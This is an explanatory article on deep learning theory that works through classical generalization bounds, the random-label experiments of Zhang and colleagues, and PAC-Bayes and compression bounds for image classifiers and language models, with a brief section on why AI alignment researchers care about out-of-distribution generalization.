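# What deep learning theory has delivered: generalization bounds, the neural tangent kernel and double descent

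## What were these theories supposed to explain?

Deep learning theory looks for mathematical explanations of why neural networks work. Neural networks are the programs behind modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, and engineers arrived at much of their design by trial and error. From about 2016, a large part of the academic effort went into explaining why networks with far more adjustable numbers than training examples still give good answers on new examples. That question "has come to animate the theory of deep learning", according to *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*.

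### Training a network and testing it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies that list by a table of parameters and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, and so on until the last layer produces an answer, for instance a score for each possible label. In the notation of Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, the whole network is $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The parameters start at random values. A training algorithm then runs the network on $n$ examples with known correct answers $y_i$ and scores each mismatch with a loss function $\ell$, which gives an average loss of

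$$\hat L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i;\theta), y_i).$$

Gradient descent computes which small change to each parameter would lower this average, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla\hat L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Most engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient $\nabla\hat L(\theta)$ from a small random batch of examples at each step.

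Training error is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong, and test error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. The difference between them is the generalization gap, which some papers call "generalization error". A small gap alone doesn't make a network useful, since a network that guesses at random does about equally badly on training examples and new ones. People want both a small gap and a low training error.

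A low training error alone proves little, because the algorithm chose the parameters to make it low. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled examples during training, then count the network's mistakes on them. With 10,000 held-out images, this estimates the true error rate to within about one percentage point. Engineers can make this measurement without a deep theory. The purpose of theory is to explain why the error is low and to predict whether it will be low for another network or dataset.

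Both the measurement and nearly all the mathematics rest on the assumption that the training examples and the new examples come from the same probability distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) makes this assumption, and so does work on double descent thirty years later. The assumption fails if someone trains a classifier on daytime photographs and uses it at night. This kind of mismatch is called distribution shift.

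### Too many parameters

Suppose ten measurements lie roughly on a straight line, with some noise. A line has only two parameters and cannot pass through all ten points, so the best-fitting line runs between them. A polynomial of degree nine has ten parameters and can pass through every point, but it usually swings wildly in between. Statisticians call this overfitting. With still more parameters, infinitely many curves fit the points perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer the sensible ones. These problems are the reason for the old rule that free parameters should not outnumber data points. Baldi, in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, traces the rule to centuries of work with simple models such as linear regression.

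Baum and Haussler quantified this worry for neural networks by asking how many training examples would guarantee an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on new ones. For a network of simple on-off units with $W$ weights, they proved that on the order of $W/\varepsilon$ examples is enough, up to a logarithmic factor, if the network gets nearly all of them right. Dropping the constants and the logarithm gives a rule of thumb that 90% accuracy takes about ten training examples per weight. They also proved that for networks with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output), any learning algorithm given substantially fewer than $W/\varepsilon$ examples will sometimes fail on *some* distributions. The theorem leaves open the possibility that real photographs need fewer examples than this worst case.

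AlexNet, the network described in the 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, about 46 parameters per photograph. In sorting test images into 1,000 classes, its first guess was wrong 39.7% of the time and its top five guesses missed the right class 18.9% of the time, considerably better than any earlier system. Baum and Haussler's rule was meant for two-class problems and simpler units, but if it is stretched to cover this case, a network of AlexNet's size would need some 150 million photographs to reach an error of 39.7%, more than a hundred times as many as AlexNet had. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that by the mid-2010s networks with tens of millions of parameters were solving problems on which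 other methods could make little progress.

AlexNet, though, may be *overparameterized* only in the loose sense of having more parameters than training examples. In the strict sense, the word means having more parameters than a model needs to fit its training data exactly. A network with 1,000 outputs has to match 1,000 numbers for every image, so *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) estimates that an exact fit to ImageNet may take around a billion parameters. Many networks trained on ImageNet were smaller.

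In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the image network Inception on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 per training image and more than enough for an exact fit. It classified every training image correctly and also got 89.05% of the test images right, where guessing would give 10%. Statisticians' standard remedy for oversized models was to add a regularizer, which discourages complicated solutions. But when Zhang and colleagues switched off two common regularizers, weight decay (which penalizes large parameters) and random cropping of the training images, test accuracy fell only to 85.75%.

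They also trained a plainer, fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters, again without the two aids. It too fitted every training image, but it got just 52.39% of the test images right. The two networks were nearly the same size and both had perfect training scores, so parameter count cannot explain why one was wrong on about 14% of test images and the other on about 48%.

Two years earlier, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, had gradually enlarged a network with one hidden layer, trained without an explicit regularizer on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 100 pixels. Training error reached zero at 32 hidden units, but test error kept falling as they added more. It did not rise even once the parameters outnumbered the 50,000 training examples, at about 455 hidden units. On the textbook account, the extra units should have increased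 test error, because they could not improve the fit to the training data but gave the network more freedom to fit noise. Neyshabur and colleagues remarked that the great majority of a large network's perfect fits would do terribly on new data, yet training kept finding good ones. They guessed that the training procedure itself favours solutions that are simple in some sense, an effect theorists now call implicit regularization.

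*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the gap in understanding to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it in 2016 by showing that the same networks that generalize well can also memorize randomly assigned labels. It was also surprising that simple gradient methods could fit the training data almost perfectly. A network's loss is a non-convex function of its parameters, meaning roughly that it has many valleys, so a method that only moves downhill might stop in a bad one. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that a large surplus of parameters lets these methods succeed anyway.

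Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the surprising behaviour is not special to neural networks and that decades-old theory explains it. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The model uses high-degree terms only where fitting the data requires them, so it draws reasonable curves through structured data, even though it can also match pure noise exactly. Extra parameters do no harm if the method favours simple solutions. That seems right, but Wilson wrote this preference into the polynomial by hand, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues wrote no such penalty into their networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept the general answer and see the remaining challenge as working out how real networks, trained on real data,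 come to favour simple solutions.

### Three programs, four tests

Three lines of research drew most of the effort.

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the generalization gap, or on test error, that holds with high probability. Theorists working on bounds wanted to find the sense in which trained networks are simple, and to derive from it a limit low enough to explain the test errors engineers measure.

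In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced a measure of how much a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. They wanted to know how a deep network's output changes during gradient descent, where it ends up, and why the trained network generalizes despite its excess parameters.

In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues wanted one account of how model size affects test error, for both the small models in statistics textbooks and the huge ones used in practice.

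A program like these can succeed in one way and fail in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of the field, holds that a useful account should state what each theory explains, what it assumes and where it stops. Simon and colleagues want a theory that makes predictions, helps engineers and is open about what it cannot describe. Most of this comes down to four questions:

1. Does the theory explain a fact that people already knew?
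2. Does it predict one that they did not know?
3. Does it change what practitioners do?
4. Does it give any information about how a model behaves outside its training data, on inputs from a different distribution?

A good explanation of the facts above has to show why some networks generalize better than others. An argument that applies equally to Inception and to the plain network of the same size does not explain why the plain network made over three times as many mistakes. Predicting new results is a harder test and provides better evidence, because a theorist who already knows the result can keep adjusting the definition of "simple" until it fits.

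A theory changes practice if engineers act differently because of it, for example by choosing another learning rate, using a larger network or collecting less data. Engineers try many things, so it also matters whether they would have found the same trick without the theory. Simon and colleagues, who are very sympathetic to theory, write that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", though they list some exceptions. A theory can still be true and interesting without being useful to engineers.

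Most of the theorists assumed a single distribution from the start, so it is a little unfair to ask their theorems to explain behaviour on other distributions. But people also use AI systems on data from outside the training distribution, and one group of researchers considers how the systems behave there the most important question.

That group works on AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what people want it to do. Alignment researchers want to know what a trained system will do in situations nobody tested, and more testing can't fully answer that. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security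 Institute, warns that a model might achieve a low training loss and still act unsafely when the inputs shift, when an adversary writes a worst-case prompt or when human oversight fails. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that most current alignment methods work by shaping the training data. These methods therefore depend on the network generalizing from that data to new cases in the intended way. Academics have studied generalization in neural networks since the 1980s, so their field seems the obvious place to look for a theory, although alignment researchers disagree about how much of what they need it will provide.

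## Why do textbook generalization bounds fail for neural networks?

Generalization bounds are the oldest of the three programs. The simplest one has a two-step proof that clearly shows where neural networks pose a problem.

### A bound in two steps

Take a single function $h$ that somebody wrote down before seeing any data. Let $L(h)$ be its true error rate and $\hat L(h)$ its error rate on $n$ independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the examples make $h$ look much better than it is:

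$$P\big(L(h) - \hat L(h) > \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the risk of failure we accept, then $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 50,000 examples and a 5% risk of failure, that is about half a percentage point. The same calculation justifies testing a network on held-out images, and Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, used held-out data to get numerically tight guarantees for deep networks. Such guarantees measure the error, with error bars, but don't explain why it is low.

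The inequality does not apply to a trained network's score on its own training data, because the algorithm picked that network for scoring well on that data. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, someone will probably get ten heads, even though each person's chance is only about one in a thousand. Picking out that person afterwards and concluding that their coin was biased would be a mistake.

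The remedy is to cover every function the learning method could have picked. Theorists call this set the hypothesis class, $\mathcal H$. The chance that at least one function in it has a misleading training score is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is $|\mathcal H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

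With probability at least $1-\delta$, no function in the class has a generalization gap above $\varepsilon$, so the bound holds for whichever function the training algorithm chooses. Uniform convergence is a guarantee that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. In the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) derive a two-sided version with $2|\mathcal H|$ in place of $|\mathcal H|$.

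A network with real-valued parameters belongs to an infinite class, but computers store parameters with finite precision. If $C$ bits are enough to write down any network in the class, the class has at most $2^C$ members, and

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with one million 32-bit parameters and 50,000 training examples is roughly comparable to the CIFAR-10 networks described above. Here $C$ is 32 million, so $C\ln 2$ is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of 14.9. An error gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but uninformative, which theorists call vacuous.

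Storing each parameter in 8 bits would only halve the bound, to about 7.4, which is still far too large to be useful. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples, or a network that fits into roughly 1,440 bits, which is about 45 parameters at 32 bits each.

### Counting more carefully

The union bound is loose because it counts functions separately even when they give the same answers on the data. For example, the rule "answer 1 if $x$ is below $a$, otherwise 0" allows infinitely many choices of $a$, but on $n$ points along a line they produce only $n+1$ different patterns of answers.

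Around 1970, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this observation to define a better measure. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every possible way of labelling them 0 or 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. It is 1 for the threshold rule, 2 for intervals on a line and 4 for upright rectangles in a plane. In these examples it equals the number of parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of sine waves that has one parameter, the frequency, and an infinite VC dimension.

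If a class has VC dimension $d$, the number of patterns it can produce on $n$ points stops doubling with each new point once $n$ passes $d$. It then grows only polynomially, to at most $(en/d)^d$. This makes the union bound much tighter, and a sharper proof reduces the bound on the gap between training and test error to order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Conversely, if a class shatters $2m$ points, then $m$ labelled examples from that set do not constrain the remaining labels, and every learning algorithm given only $m$ examples fails on some distribution.

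For neural networks, however, the VC dimension is very large. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that the largest possible VC dimension for $W$ weights in $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. It therefore grows faster than the number of weights. As a result, a bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ is vacuous for any network with many more weights than examples. Van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, still presents this conflict with practice to students as "a first glimpse of a mystery".

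The VC dimension describes the worst possible set of inputs. Perhaps real photographs are harder to label arbitrarily. Rademacher complexity allows for this by using the actual inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$R = \text{average over } \sigma \text{ of } \max_{h \text{ in } \mathcal H} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}.$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each input is labeled $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin toss, and the complexity is how well the best function in the class agrees with those labels, averaged over many rounds of tossing. It is 1 if the class always contains a function that matches every label, and close to 0 if no function does better than chance. For two-class problems, test error is at most training error plus roughly this number, with a small extra term to allow for an unrepresentative training sample. Training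 a real network on random labels is a simple way to check whether the number is small.

### Stability of the training algorithm

Another approach bounds the generalization gap using properties of the training algorithm instead of the size of the class. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set changes the loss on any input by at most some small amount $\beta$. Since no single example has much influence, the network should do about as well on examples it never saw, and the average generalization gap is at most $\beta$.

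Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved bounds of this kind for stochastic gradient descent. Imagine two training runs with the same random choices, on datasets that differ in one example. A step draws that example with probability $1/n$. When this happens, the two sets of parameters move apart by at most $2\eta M$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M$ limits how steeply the loss can change. On every other step both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex, meaning that it forms a single valley, and the steps are small, these shared steps cannot push the runs further apart. Adding up over the whole run gives the formula in the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018):

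$$\text{average gap} \le \frac{2M^2}{n}\sum_t \eta_t.$$

The approach was attractive because its bound does not include the parameter count. But a deep network's loss is not convex, so small differences can grow from step to step. The guarantee for nonconvex losses therefore covers only a few passes through the data, and engineers usually make many more.

Even so, the mood in early 2016 was one of cautious optimism, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*.

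### Training on random labels

In November 2016, Zhang and colleagues released their experiments on four networks: the small Inception, the plain network with three hidden layers, a small AlexNet, and a plain network with one hidden layer. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, and then again after replacing every label with a random class, so a photograph of a dog might be labeled "airplane". They kept the learning rates and other settings the same.

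| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

None of these runs used weight decay or random cropping. Each network memorized essentially all of the 50,000 random labels but did no better than guessing on new images. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, fitting random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting true ones.

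Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of all images in the same way, then shuffled each image differently, and finally replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training data. Inception began fitting noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels, possibly because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do. In other experiments, they randomized only a fraction of the labels. Training error stayed at zero, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. When only some labels were random, the networks learned the remaining pattern and memorized the wrong labels at the same time.

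Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on about 1.28 million ImageNet images with labels assigned at random from 1,000 classes. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

The capacity to memorize was in a sense unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only $2n+d$ weights can give any desired outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The hidden units share one set of weights, which maps each input to a different point on a line. Each unit switches on just before one of the points and stays on for all later ones. One can then set the output weights from left to right, using each to correct the output at its unit's point without changing the outputs at earlier points. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, about 102,000 weights are enough.

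The random-label runs also show that ordinary training finds networks that memorize the whole dataset, so the set of networks that gradient descent can reach is itself large enough to memorize it. Before 2016, theorists could have hoped that gradient descent never reaches such networks. They could then have counted only the networks it does reach and obtained a much smaller class.

### Did regularization keep the networks simple?

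Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularizers shrink the class of functions a network can learn in practice. With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and the three-layer plain network still reached 100% training accuracy on random CIFAR-10 labels, and the one-layer network reached 99.21%. AlexNet failed to converge, so weight decay may have prevented memorization in that one set-up. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

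They then removed regularizers from networks trained on the true labels. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell only slightly. On ImageNet, removing weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. The error rate nearly doubled, so *The paper that killed deep learning theory* goes too far in describing the effect as small on both datasets. Restoring augmentation alone raised accuracy to 72.95%. Still, 59.80% is about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Regularizers improve networks considerably, but networks keep most of their ability to generalize without them, and a theory has to explain why.

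### Which bounds the experiment rules out

Suppose a theorem bounds the generalization gap by a number $B$ that depends only on the hypothesis class, the training algorithm, the images and the number of examples. The theorem must also hold when the labels are random. Inception's gap on random labels was about 0.9, so $B$ must be at least about 0.9, unless the sample was very unusual. Because $B$ does not depend on the labels, it is just as large for the true labels, where Inception's gap was about 0.14. This is a much more serious problem than the figure of 14.9 above, which might have come from careless counting, because no better proof can bring $B$ below about 0.9.

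The argument rules out the finite-class bound, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations for generalization. Rademacher complexity depends on the images, but both runs use the same images, and the experiment suggests that its value is close to 1, the maximum. The coin-toss definition is for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same result for related two-class problems.

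Uniform stability fails for the same reason. Its definition covers every training set, including randomly labelled ones, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.9 for any training procedure that memorizes random labels. Hardt and colleagues' theorem still holds for short runs, but it cannot explain why networks generalize after the long runs that engineers use.

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) turned the argument into a general test. A measure that comes out the same on real and randomized data cannot explain generalization. But a measure can pass this test and still not explain generalization well. Training time, for example, passes because random labels take longer to fit.

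The experiment does not rule out several kinds of bound. Training on true labels and training on random labels produce different networks, even if both fit their training data perfectly, so a bound may depend on some property of the *trained network*, such as the size of its weights or how much it can be compressed. A theorist can also assume something about how the true labels relate to the images, or use a weaker, data-dependent kind of stability, although Zhang and colleagues noted that such notions had been hard to use. The argument also does not apply to a set-up that cannot fit random labels, as may be true of AlexNet with weight decay.

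Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) concluded in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that we may learn "nothing at all" about a network's test performance from its training performance. That is right if training performance is all we know, but inspecting the weights as well gives us more information.

### What became of the program

The 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues won a best-paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and redirected the field. Zhang and colleagues suggested studying which of the many perfect fits the training algorithm picks. For a linear model that starts from zero, stochastic gradient descent picks the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters. A closely related method that fitted all the training labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.2% without any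 regularizer. But a small norm was not a reliable sign of a good model, since preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error.

Many theorists who kept working on bounds turned to properties of the trained network, such as its norms and margins, its compressed size or, in PAC-Bayes bounds, its distance from a distribution fixed in advance. The random-label argument does not rule out these bounds, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several of them can get worse as the training set grows. Other theorists kept working on stability, with results as recent as *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026).

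*The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 sequel to the LessWrong post, concludes that nobody has yet found a bound that explains generalization. Both titles deliberately exaggerate, and both posts cover only the part of the theory that tries to extend classical statistical bounds to deep networks. Their author soon softened the verdict on the wider field in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after finding the work on infinitely wide and deep networks more interesting than expected.

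The simple bound at the start of this section can also be tightened. Its union bound gives each of the $2^C$ possible networks an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$, but the proof still works with unequal shares if we choose them before seeing the data. A network with a larger share gets a tighter bound, so a theorist who guesses beforehand which kinds of network training will favour can get a bound much lower than 14.9.

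## How were bounds made to say something about real networks?

Write $P(h)\,\delta$ for the share of the failure probability that network $h$ gets in advance, where the numbers $P(h)$ add up to at most 1. If we apply Hoeffding's inequality to each network with its own share, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all networks at once,

$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

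The share of the network that training found has taken the place of the size of the hypothesis class.

### The compression bound

A convenient way to set the shares is by file size. Fix a file format in advance, and let $C(h)$ be the number of bits that network $h$ takes up in it. Each extra bit halves the network's share, and a small correction keeps the total below 1. Then $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is at most $C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h)$, which gives the compression bound:

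$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

In the simple bound of the previous section, $C$ was the number of bits sufficient to describe any network in the class, but here it is the length of the file for one particular network. A network with a million parameters can have a short file if, for example, most of them are zero. The file doesn't have to include anything the theorist fixes before seeing the data, such as the architecture, the decompression program and the random starting weights, which a computer can regenerate from a seed.

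Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with 50,000 examples still limits the network's description to about 1,440 bits, or two or three lines of plain text. A network with a million 32-bit parameters would have to be compressed by a factor of about 22,000 without losing accuracy.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a whole cloud of networks instead of one. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The theorist fixes a distribution $P$ over networks before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution $Q$. To classify an image, we draw a network at random from $Q$ and use its answer. David McAllester proved the first such bound in the late 1990s, and Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give it in this form:

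$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{n}{\delta} + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

$L(Q)$ and $\hat L(Q)$ are the true error and the training error, averaged over networks drawn from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$ over the same draws. It is zero if training leaves $Q$ equal to $P$, and large if $Q$ gives high probability to networks that were very improbable under $P$. The bound still holds if $P$ is badly chosen, but it is loose.

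If $Q$ consists of a single network, the divergence is just $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$, so the compression bound is essentially a special case. Spreading $Q$ over many networks makes the penalty smaller. If a weight can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4 without harming the network's answers, its second decimal place doesn't need to be specified, and the divergence counts only the digits that matter. The limit is the same as before, since a divergence of 1,000 nats is about 1,440 bits.

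### A noisy network for handwritten digits

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and were trained on 55,000 MNIST images for an easy task, telling the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9.

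They first trained each network normally. Then they replaced every weight with a normal distribution centred on its trained value, and ran gradient descent on the PAC-Bayes bound itself. This second run adjusted both the centre and the width of each distribution. More noise lowers the divergence from the prior $P$ but raises the training error, so the run had to balance the two. They also centred $P$ on the random starting weights instead of on zero, so that the divergence depended on how far the weights had moved during training rather than on their size.

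For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits for 471,000 parameters. The noisy network misclassified 2.8% of the training images, and the bound on its true error was 16.1%. (The square-root formula above would give about 24%, but Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version that helps when the training error is close to zero.) Across all six networks trained on true labels, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, about five or six times the noisy networks' measured test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%. The bounds don't apply to the original networks, which had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%.

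That was still a big step, because the best known upper limits on these networks' VC dimensions were between 26 and 187 million, far too large to give a useful bound with 55,000 examples. On random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the new bound became vacuous, as it should.

### Compressed image classifiers

Optimizing the bound changes the network. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, started instead from the common engineering practice of compressing networks to fit them onto phones. They took LeNet-5, an early image network with 431,000 parameters, and removed all but 1.5% of its weights. They then rounded the rest to a short list of values and added a little noise, which reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB. The resulting error bound on MNIST with all ten digits was 46%, compared with a 90% error rate for random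 guessing.

For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a network designed to be small, to an effective size of 350 KiB. They bounded its error at 96.5%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%, so the bound is technically non-vacuous, but the pruned network was wrong on only about 40% of validation images. In both cases the bound applies to the compressed and noisy network. They estimated that the bound would be sharp if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could be compressed to about 30 KiB.

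Lotfi and colleagues compressed much harder in 2022, by restricting training from the start. They wrote the network's parameters as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point and $P$ is now a fixed random matrix. Training can only adjust the short list of numbers $w$. A seed regenerates $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the file needs to hold only $w$. They then rounded each entry of $w$ to one of a few learned values and gave the commonest values the shortest codes. They could also choose the length of $w$ to suit the task, at a cost of a few extra bits. For MNIST the file shrank to 0.38 KB, about 3,000 bits, which is roughly twice the 1,440-bit budget.

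| Dataset | Bound of Zhou and colleagues | Bound of Lotfi and colleagues | Same, with $P$ fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.6% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the middle column are a large improvement except on ImageNet. But the bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 is far above the error of about 14% that Zhang and colleagues measured for their small Inception network. It also holds only for the compressed network, and Lotfi and colleagues left open whether such a guarantee can extend to the uncompressed original. With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% however long they made $w$.

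Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The pretrained network doesn't depend on the CIFAR-10 images, so the compressed file has to hold only the changes made to it during training on CIFAR-10. This technique became very important for language models.

### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its usual loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019, have a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that number is vacuous.

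Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to deal with two new difficulties. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so they treated each whole document as a single example. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model may give the true next token a probability close to zero, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs a limited range. They therefore mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing:

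$$p_{\text{smoothed}} = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V},$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens. This limits the loss to a range of width $\Delta = \log_2\!\big(1 + (1-\alpha)V/\alpha\big)$, which multiplies the square-root penalty. A larger $\alpha$ narrows the range but makes the predictions worse.

The compression method, called SubLoRA, combines two others. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. SubLoRA generates these thin tables from an even shorter list of numbers, using the method from the image experiments.

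For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, trained on a collection of web pages, the bound was 12.12 bits per token. The compressed model's measured loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, so the bound was fairly close for that model. But a loss of 10.53 bits is poor, equivalent to guessing at random among about 1,500 tokens, and Lotfi and colleagues report that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The same architecture without compression reached 4.35 bits, equivalent to about 20 tokens, but its bound was 70.76 bits. With SubLoRA, they got non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 849 million parameters, all between 11.95 and 12.12 bits.

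#### Counting tokens instead of documents

A training set has far more tokens than documents, so a theorem that counts each token as an example can afford a much bigger file. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, proved one. Tokens depend on what comes before them, but the difference between a token's actual loss and its expected loss, given the preceding text, averages out to zero at every step. A sequence of totals built from such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality does for martingales what Hoeffding's does for independent examples. The bound looks familiar:

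$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on a redrawn token } i\big] \le \text{training loss} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}},$$

with $m$ now the number of tokens.

The left-hand side of the bound keeps every passage of the training text fixed and only the token that follows is redrawn, so the bound does not cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are plausible at most points in a text, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by remembering the original ones. Their argument is reasonable, but the guarantee is still narrower than the one for whole documents.

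In return, the compression can be much milder. Lotfi and colleagues rounded the weights of trained models, a step called quantization. For LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, they used publicly available 2-bit versions and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Quantized model | Bound, bits per token | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 79.19% |
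| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 89.50% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.50% |
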